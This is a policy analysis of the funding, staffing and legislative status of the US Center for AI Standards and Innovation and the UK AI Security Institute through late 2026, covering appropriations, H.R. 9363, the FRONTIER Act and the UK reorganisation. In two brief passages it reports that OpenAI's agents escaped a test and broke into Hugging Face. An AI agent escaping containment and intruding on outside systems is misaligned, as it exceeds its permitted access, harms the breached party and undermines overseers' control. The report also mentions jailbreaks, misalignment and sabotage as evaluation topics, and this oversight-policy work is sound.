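The Senate's proposal for fiscal 2027 is still a draft. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), dated 12 November, carries a notice that it is for the committee's own use before debate. Days later, the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said whether or when members would meet to debate the bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

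The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields that the committee wants to support at NIST and other science agencies. The bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to a summary by the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is well below the $1.85 billion for 2026, though the two totals may not cover the same accounts. The House bill has $725 million for NIST's research programmes, excluding projects that individual members requested, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The centre's funding will come out of NIST's budget, but these figures do not determine how much it will get, and the experience of 2026 suggests that its funding need not rise or fall with NIST's total.

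Until Congress agrees on full-year funding, the centre depends on the continuing resolution that runs to 11 December, and can presumably spend at its 2026 rate. At $10 million a year, that is about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October, or about $5 million in total if Congress extends the resolution to 31 March.

That is enough to keep existing staff but not to plan for growth, even though Kratsios and members of both parties have said that the centre needs more money. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year, but no law yet provides more than $10 million, so its director has to budget for that amount. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that research agencies also remain vulnerable to attempts by the administration to delay or redirect their money. Congress has not yet settled the wording in the 2027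 bills that would protect it.

### Staff and pay

The centre is small. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. The US centre's budget tightly limits recruitment. If a specialist costs $250,000 in salary and another 30 per cent in benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for roughly 30 people and leaves nothing for computing or travel.

That salary is close to the most the government can offer. Federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The paper describes this as a fraction of what companies pay even an average AI specialist, and adds that federal hiring is slow. A larger appropriation would let the centre hire more people, but raising the maximum salary would require Congress or the administration to create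 special pay rules.

Kratsios wants the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to other work. This suits a body that cannot offer a long career, and it brings in people who know how the newest models work. But they may leave before a long project is finished, and most will either come from the companies whose models they test or hope to work there later.

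The centre has hired a few leading specialists despite its insecure position. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, and Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. The insecurity may matter more to the next thirty hires, who would have less influence over their own work and less reputation to fall back on if the centre closed. Transformer suggests that a statute would help with recruitment, but there are no figures on applications or resignations to test that.

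The centre's workload has grown while its appropriation has stayed the same. In February 2026 it took on a programme of standards for AI agents, systems that can make decisions and act with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists research on agents' security and identity among the programme's tasks. In March the centre agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate the AI tools that federal agencies use. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that this work includes guidelines for checking tools before agencies adopt them and ways to measure their performance afterwards. Both tasks are clearly useful to the public, but they take time from people who could be testing the most advanced models.

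### Four setbacks in 2026

In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, the Commerce Department's choice to lead the centre, after four days in the post. Burns was a respected former researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. By early May, Chris Fall was the director.

Neither more money nor a law that merely established the centre would have kept Burns in the job, because the executive would still have chosen its head. Congress would have had to give the director a fixed term or limit the grounds for dismissal, which it rarely does for an office inside a department. Even then, the White House could have blocked his appointment. The removal may also have damaged recruitment, since the people best qualified to test advanced models often come from the few companies that build them. Candidates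 from those companies now have reason to wonder whether a quarrel between their former employer and the president could end the job.

On 5 May, NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

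Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section on these agreements from its website without explanation. The deletion did not necessarily affect the agreements, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models as before. But other companies and the public could no longer read the government's account of what the three developers had agreed to. A statute could have prevented this by requiring the department to publish a list of its agreements and their main terms. Without that requirement, neither a statute nor a larger budget for the centre would have taken the decision away from the department.

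In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. This was a more serious loss, because publication is one of the few ways a voluntary testing body can influence a company. Some findings, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard, should stay secret, but a complete stop also withholds findings that carry no such danger and prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the centre's work.

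Congress could have required by law that the reports be published, except for sensitive details. The administration could still have applied that exception broadly or published late, but it would have had to justify doing so under the wording of the statute. More funding would have produced more reports, but those would have gone unpublished too.

The centre also had little influence on the year's largest decisions about AI models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline. Fall was briefed on its abilities and held technical meetings with the company and with officials. But according to Transformer, the outcome in Anthropic's case depended on a contest among people close to the president,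 including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The treasury secretary and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to the models.

This account comes from reporting on private discussions, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports work on AI safety. But it is consistent with the centre's legal position, since nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to follow the centre's advice. A statute could have required the Commerce Department to obtain a technical assessment from the centre before restricting a model, and to give written reasons for departing from it. The department would then have had to consider the centre's advice but could still have made the final decision. The government's authority to restrict AI providers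 was also in question after the disputes with Anthropic, and a Congressional Research Service report of 31 July set out options for Congress, according to MeriTalk.

More money might have helped here, unlike in the other three cases. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that the US centre found. These lists are an imperfect measure, since some of the US centre's testing is classified and developers may leave out its findings. Still, a larger staff might have found more, and officials may listen more closely to a body whose discoveries developers have had to fix. The UK institute has no statute either, yet it has more influence within its government, which suggests that a statute is not essential.

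### The June order and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 on early access to AI models. As the White House then worked on voluntary standards for models, Transformer reported that the centre was expected to have a "crucial" role. An executive order can direct the centre to test models before release and other departments to use the results, but it cannot provide money or new legal powers. The next president can also revoke it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

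In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton works outside the Commerce Department and has more direct access to the president than the head of a NIST office. He could use the centre as his technical staff, which would give its findings a route to the president that they lacked in the Anthropic case. If he turned to the intelligence agencies for testing instead, the centre would be left mainly with standards and its dealings with industry. Because no statute assigns model testing to the centre, the president can choose either arrangement and change it later.

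## Bills to write the US centre into law

Several members of Congress tried in 2026 to write the US centre into law, but none of their proposals had been enacted by the start of December. The furthest along is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, which Jay Obernolte introduced on 18 June with three other Republicans and one Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 later that month.

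### What H.R. 9363 would establish

The committee replaced the original bill with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, and three months to appoint a director. The new name keeps the initials CAISI. While the law was in force, the Secretary could not close the centre or move it out of NIST. The bill has no clause transferring the present centre's staff, testing agreements or files, so the Secretary would presumably have to arrange the transfer.

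The director's duties would cover most of what the centre does now. They would include evaluating AI systems for risks to national or economic security, comparing American systems with those of foreign adversaries, and helping NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards. The director would also have to examine defences against seven kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The committee added three subjects by amendment. Bill Foster's covers standards for testing AI agents, and Valerie Foushee's covers research into how systems reach their outputs. George Whitesides's covers evaluating AI systems' ability to carry out AI research on their own, where the centre finds this practicable.

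If these duties became law, a Secretary could no longer drop model testing by memorandum. But the list of duties is long, and the bill does not specify how to divide staff among them. A Secretary who preferred standards work could assign most of the staff to it and keep a small testing team.

Testing would remain voluntary. The director would have to set up a process through which developers could agree to classified or unclassified evaluations, but would have no power to make or enforce rules. In return, the information companies share would be exempt from freedom of information requests and could not be published without their consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the companies' related activities.

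That last protection could reduce the centre's value to the rest of government. Obernolte has called the centre's model evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", MeriTalk reported. Regulators could still use its general testing methods, but they could not act on a specific weakness that a company had disclosed to the centre. A company might even share damaging information with the centre to keep regulators from using it, unless courts read the clause narrowly.

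Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. This would have been weak protection in June 2026, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing, because the director works for the Commerce Secretary and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The bill also does not require a public list of testing agreements, so the department could remove them from its website again.

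The director would gain a seat in any interagency process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This clause might increase the centre's influence more than any other. In the dispute over Anthropic's models, it would have given the centre a place in formal meetings between departments, though not in private conversations among the president's advisers.

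The Secretary could also hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay. Their pay could not exceed the vice president's official salary, which is only modestly above the usual federal limit. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15, then withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear.

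| | What H.R. 9363 would put into law | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A centre within NIST for five years | Whether the centre continues afterwards |
| Mission | A list of duties, including model evaluations | How much staff time each duty gets |
| Leadership | A director with relevant experience | The Commerce Secretary's choice of director and decision to replace one |
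| Money | An authorisation of $20 million a year | The amount Congress appropriates each year |
| Staff | Up to 15 posts on special terms | The size of the rest of the staff |
| Access to models | A process for voluntary agreements | Each developer's decision to take part |
| Publication | Permission to publish evaluations | The director's decision, and companies' consent for information they supplied |

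### What the committee changed

Some of the committee's changes to the bill go beyond the "conforming and technical changes" described in its record. The June draft would have required the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices after consulting AI developers. The committee's version drops this duty and puts the centre's publications through NIST's internal review where practicable.

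The draft also focused on "covered frontier systems", which the centre would have defined. The new version refers to systems with "national or economic security implications", which could include less advanced ones. The centre would have to coordinate the definition with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the government's cybersecurity agency. Companies in countries the law treats as foreign adversaries could no longer sign testing agreements, although the centre could still evaluate their systems.

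Foushee withdrew another amendment, which would have added child safety to the evaluations. The named threats would also have included misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and sabotage by models. The director could probably study these anyway under a general clause, but would have no specific duty to do so.

### Why the figure stayed at $20 million

Both versions authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. The annual amount is twice what the centre received for 2026. It would pay for about 60 specialists instead of 30, if Congress appropriated all of it and the centre spent none of it on computing.

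Obernolte considered $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to replace it with $100 million for each of the six years, but he withdrew it, so the approved bill still has $20 million. The majority's record and House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* both confirm the withdrawal. Obernolte's separate Great American AI Act draft also has $100 million a year, which makes it easy to confuse with the amendment.

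The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but wanted to "authorize CAISI in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". According to Roll Call, Obernolte said it was too early to know how much the centre needed, and expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for a full House vote. Neither man is reported to have mentioned a House rule that required $20 million. Babin was probably concerned that a larger sum would create opposition to a bill that had none.

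If the bill became law, House rules would treat the $20 million as a ceiling on the centre's appropriations. The House could waive the ceiling, but the figure, which the sponsors chose to help the bill pass, could still make it harder to increase the centre's budget later.

Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an alternative of $38 million for fiscal 2027 alone, then withdrew it. Ten million dollars of that would have repaid an existing loan to the Commerce Department, apparently the one from the Technology Modernization Fund, leaving the centre $28 million for its work. The approved bill sets nothing aside for repayment, so the money might come out of the centre's annual budget.

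### The end date

The section of law that creates the centre would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 15 January 2027, the section would expire on 15 January 2032, about eight and a half months before the last authorised fiscal year ends on 30 September. If the $20 million authorised for that year were spread evenly, about $14 million would fall after the expiry date.

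Later funding kept the Commission on Civil Rights open, but an appropriation for 2032 might not do the same for the centre. Congress set the centre's 2026 funding in an explanatory statement, so the centre would have a weaker case for staying open than the Commission did unless the 2032 spending law itself named the centre.

The Commerce Secretary could probably continue the work without the law, as the department does now. But the centre would lose its special hiring authority and its right to a seat in White House processes. It would also lose the confidentiality clause, which is in the same section. Other laws protect trade secrets, but they might not stop a regulator from using what a company had told the centre. A developer with an unreleased model in late 2031 might wait for the renewal vote before sharing it with the centre.

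Neither version of the bill gives a reason for the five-year limit, and the committee's record lists no amendment to change it. The usual arguments for temporary laws may apply: the limit could make the bill easier to pass, and Congress would have to review duties written for the AI systems of 2026. The bill's required annual reports on the centre's goals, staffing gaps and findings about new AI capabilities would help with that review.

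But those reports would come from the Commerce Secretary, who is responsible for the centre, and the bill requires no independent evaluation before the deadline. Congress could therefore renew the centre or let it lapse without good evidence of its performance. Congress could avoid some of the harm by, for example, making the confidentiality rules permanent and putting an end date only on the hiring authority.

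### Whether to leave the standards institute

The bill would keep the centre in NIST. It would allow, but not require, the Secretary to study whether the centre should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency. The bill does not state a preferred outcome.

As a separate agency, the centre could have its own appropriation and a director who reported directly to the Secretary. NIST could no longer give it less money than Congress intended or delay its reports in internal review. But the centre would lose close contact with NIST's measurement laboratories, and some companies may trust NIST more because it does not regulate them. A small agency would also need its own lawyers, recruiters and contract staff, which would be expensive on a budget of $10 million or $20 million.

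Leaving NIST would not protect the centre from political interference, since the White House and the Commerce Department removed the director and deleted the web page in 2026. A director closer to the Secretary might have more influence but also face more pressure.

### Broader proposals

In the Senate, the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell want to establish the centre in law through the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 26 February 2026) presents the centre mainly as a developer of voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations. Other parts of the bill would create AI test facilities with national laboratories, prize competitions and public datasets. The announcement gives no budget for the centre and no end date. It describes the new version as reflecting Trump's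 AI plan and the centre's 2025 rebranding, which may make the bill easier for Republicans to support.

On 4 June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presents it as a draft for comment before formal introduction. The draft uses text from the Young and Cantwell bill to establish the centre under a director whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the draft would give the centre $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal limits.

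The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that this block would expire unless Congress renewed it. If Congress enacted both the block and H.R. 9363 but then renewed neither, states could regulate model development again from about 2030, and the federal centre would lose its legal basis about two years later.

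Supporters of national rules argue that companies should not have to follow a different law in every state. OpenAI took a similar position in a blueprint of 2 June, calling for a stronger US centre and a federal framework that would be modelled on state laws and then replace them (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Civil society organisations, AI safety advocates and labour groups objected to the draft's limit on state laws, and one advocacy group called it "a generational mistake". Democrats in Congress also criticised it, while some Republicans feared that the draft's rules would slow innovation.

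H.R. 9363 avoids most of this dispute because it does not regulate companies or override state laws. The committee's page on the bill lists endorsements from SeedAI, an AI policy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. According to the legislative news site Legis1, consumer advocates and progressive Democrats wanted binding rules on AI safety and content labelling. Removing the most disputed measures probably helped the bill pass without opposition, but the bill would leave developers free to refuse every test.

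On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a regulatory bill developed from one part of their draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, in charge of the rules. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them and pay for an independent audit each year. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

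A company would count as a large developer if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over three years, had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also face assessments by organisations that the under secretary licenses. The bill would let the under secretary raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

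If both House bills became law as written, the Commerce Department would have both a voluntary testing centre and a regulator of the same companies. The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 would prevent the regulator from using what those companies shared with the centre. This might make developers more willing to cooperate with the centre, but the under secretary would have to collect the same evidence again using powers under the FRONTIER Act.

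### The defence bill and the next Congress

H.R. 9363 does not appear to have moved since June. The bill tracker Modern Action lists the committee vote as the bill's latest action. There is no report of a committee vote on the Young and Cantwell bill, and the Great American AI Act remains a draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees in July and lists nothing later. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, had wanted a committee vote in September. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

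The annual defence authorisation act is the most likely way for an AI measure to pass before the end of the year. Most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed as part of that act, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for fiscal 2027 by mid-October. The committee versions include provisions on autonomous weapons and buying AI systems, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation.

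Congress had not settled the final defence bill by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for the bill to include controls on AI chip exports, and names four chip bills whose provisions might be added. None of the proposals to establish the centre is among them. Negotiators could still add one, but there is no public sign that they intend to.

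Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and need new committee votes. An earlier bill for such a centre lapsed this way a few months after the Science Committee approved it in September 2024, at the session described in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*.

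If Congress passed H.R. 9363 unchanged in November 2027, the section would expire in November 2032, a few weeks after the last authorised fiscal year ended. During those weeks, the centre would have a legal basis but no authorisation of appropriations, though Congress could still fund it.

Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will control the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

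Those numbers favour a modest bill with support from both parties, such as H.R. 9363. Democrats may want more now that they have majorities, especially since a Secretary chosen by Trump would appoint the centre's director. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is already revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, require more reporting of safety incidents, and add audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If Democratic leaders combine the centre's mandate with that bill, the centre could gain a regulator to work with, but its legal footing would depend on a bill that is much harder to pass.

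## The UK AI Security Institute: large budgets and no statute

The UK institute does much the same work as the US centre, with about eight times the budget and a multi-year funding plan. But Parliament has never passed an act to establish it, and in July 2026 a new prime minister abolished the department it belonged to.

### From taskforce to security institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. A foundation model is a large AI system that developers can adapt to many uses. In November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

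The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two main reasons for testing models inside government: developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and only governments could run tests that depended on secret national security information. Neither reason required a statute, and Sunak's government did not propose one.

Labour won the July 2024 general election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to the announcement as reproduced by the trade association ADS in *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

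Observers disagreed about whether the institute's remit had grown or shrunk. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) described a broader mandate that added AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses to the original work on safety. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) described a move away from work on the wider social harms of AI. No act of Parliament lists the institute's duties, so no legal text could settle the question.

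The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks in the name of security could clear models before they were ready. It wanted evaluators kept separate from partnerships with industry. The UK institute depends on those partnerships for access to models, so a minister could not fully meet this demand without another way to get that access.

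### What the money covers

The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The two figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

The £240 million came from the spending review of June 2025, which set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their capital budgets, which include most research, up to 2029–30. Spread over the four years from 2026–27, £240 million is £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million. Over three years it would be £80 million a year, about a fifth more. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British annual budget. That makes the British figure roughly £60 million, which suggests the money covers four years. If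 so, the spending review kept the institute's budget about the same.

The October 2026 Budget added to this. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises "an additional £120 million" for the institute but doesn't specify the period it covers. The same announcement spreads £23 million for a separate AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million also covers three years, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to about £100 million. Over four years, it would bring the annual budget to about £90 million.

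| Sum | When the government announced it | Years it covers | Is it new money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | Start-up funding for the taskforce | Yes, for a new body |
| £240 million | June 2025 | From 2026–27, probably to 2029–30 | Probably continues existing funding for the most part |
| £120 million | October 2026 | Not stated | The Treasury calls it additional |

The government's larger totals do not show the institute's share. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street press release from 1 December, says the Budget provides another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The £200 million is less than the £240 million for the institute alone, so the two figures must cover different things.

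Even without exact years, a funding plan like this makes it easier to offer long contracts and start long studies. Mint reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many of them took a pay cut to join. The institute has evidently been able to recruit specialists without a statute. It is harder to tell how much the funding plan helped, because the institute also offers early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence ministers.

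The plan is only a promise. In November 2023, Sunak's government said it would maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Labour was free to drop that commitment, and a later government could drop the present settlement.

### The legal power behind the spending

A British department needs both money voted by Parliament and a legal power to spend it on a particular activity. The yearly Supply and Appropriation Acts provide the money. Under the Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, the power to carry out a function that continues from year to year should normally come from specific legislation.

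The rule dates from a 1932 agreement between the Treasury and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. It is meant to stop governments from building up permanent programmes through annual spending votes, which the Commons passes with little debate. Under the handbook, the annual acts are sufficient authority for routine administration and for programmes that either last no more than two years or cost no more than a set limit, which is £1.75 million a year in recent editions.

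The institute is in its fourth year and far above that limit, so it needs another source of authority. The most likely one is the Science and Technology Act 1965, which gives ministers a general power to pay for scientific research and for spreading its results. Testing AI models and publishing the findings fits that description well.

If so, the institute complies with the Treasury's rule without having a statute of its own. But the 1965 act only permits ministers to fund research. It does not oblige them to test AI models, and they could use the same power to fund a different institute, or not fund one at all. The rule therefore protects Parliament's control over spending but gives the institute very little security.

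### The reorganisation of July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first day in office. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet published on 22 July, lists where the department's work went. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital services went to the culture department. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the civil service moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

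Burnham did not need an act of Parliament to do this. A prime minister can rearrange departments at will, and the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 allows the government to transfer statutory functions, property and contracts by order. The institute had no statutory duties to transfer.

The fact sheet's main reason for closing DSIT was that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors" but the basis of all industry, culture and public services, and so belong in the departments where they can have the most direct effect. For AI, it stressed economic growth and faster adoption by the civil service. None of these reasons concerned testing dangerous models, and the institute moved because the rest of AI policy did.

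The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, opposed the change. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called it a mistake because DSIT had just recovered from the disruption of its creation. She wrote that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She also doubted that the centre of government would be better at getting departments to adopt AI, since the Government Digital Service had struggled with a similar task when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

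People close to AI policy also objected. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to the business magazine Raconteur. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the government, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Downing Street replied that spreading DSIT's functions across other departments would make technology an engine of economic growth.

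Hogarth's warning deserves some weight because his institute competes for staff with companies that pay much more. But there are no public figures on resignations or delayed tests since July, so his warning remains a prediction. The indirect evidence is mixed. The institute was testing the newest models again by October. But in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet his parliamentary committee, and had then proposed a date when its members were away. The delay coincided with the reorganisation, although Byrne does not blame the reorganisation for it. The institute's website still placed it within the abolished department on 30 November.

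The institute also moved as a whole and kept its name, so it was disrupted less than DSIT. Under the rule Lewis applied to American agencies, such a transfer would not count as the end of an agency. The Cabinet Office may suit the institute better, because it is closer to the prime minister and to the officials who manage national emergencies.

A statute would not necessarily have prevented the move. British acts often give duties to "the Secretary of State", a title that several cabinet ministers share, and a prime minister can usually pass such duties from one of them to another. Parliament could have given the institute more protection by making it a separate legal body with its own board, staff and budget. Closing DSIT would then have changed the minister responsible for the institute but not its internal organisation. Parliament created such a body in a 2022 act that established the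 Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of high-risk research. Ministers cannot use their power to dissolve ARIA during its first ten years.

### Seventeen days without access

The institute's greatest difficulty in 2026 came from an American company, Anthropic. In June the institute was still one of "only a handful" of organisations with access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release, a minister told the House of Lords (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

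When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days.

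On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited the access to weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model other than the one from Anthropic. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

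The institute's budget and multi-year plan did not protect it here. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute would need legislation to compel companies to share models. Parliament could, for example, forbid companies from offering an advanced model in Britain until the institute has tested it.

Such a law would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. But an American company facing a conflict between British law and a White House request could delay its British launch, which would leave British customers without the product and the institute without the model. The law would also do little about models that a company uses only internally. A developer may keep its most capable system internal for months, and several of the dangerous incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

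### The argument over a statute

The British debate mixes two proposals. One would regulate AI companies by law, perhaps with the institute as the regulator. The other would give the institute a legal existence of its own and could leave testing voluntary. Most politicians who call for an AI bill mean the first.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after the election, the government had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. The article proposed a law banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, and suggested that the institute enforce it. A public petition opened in May 2025, listed on Parallel Parliament as *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*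 (2025), sought legal authority for the institute to evaluate models before deployment. It also asked for teams from the institute to work inside existing regulators. The petition had 15 signatures at an early count.

Ministers disagreed. In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", for example by the regulator of the industry that uses them. The institute's role was to build evidence about risks and inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Regulation at the point of use works best for harms that appear when a bank or hospital uses an AI system. It does less about dangers that arise while a developer is training a model, because no industry regulator is responsible for that stage.

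In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which gave Parliament a reason to return to the subject. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she questioned a lobbying role at Anthropic for Clifford, who intended to remain chair of ARIA. The government's 7 September statement on AI policy listed no bill on the most advanced models.

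A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, went further than Onwurah and called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee had taken evidence from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Narayan during its inquiry into AI. The new regulator could take in the institute or leave it as a separate source of technical advice, and the choice would affect developers' willingness to share models with the institute.

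By October, ministers' language had become firmer. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The measures were more tentative, as the government would only explore changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament and look at ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the reporting rules might cover only the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not the AI companies.

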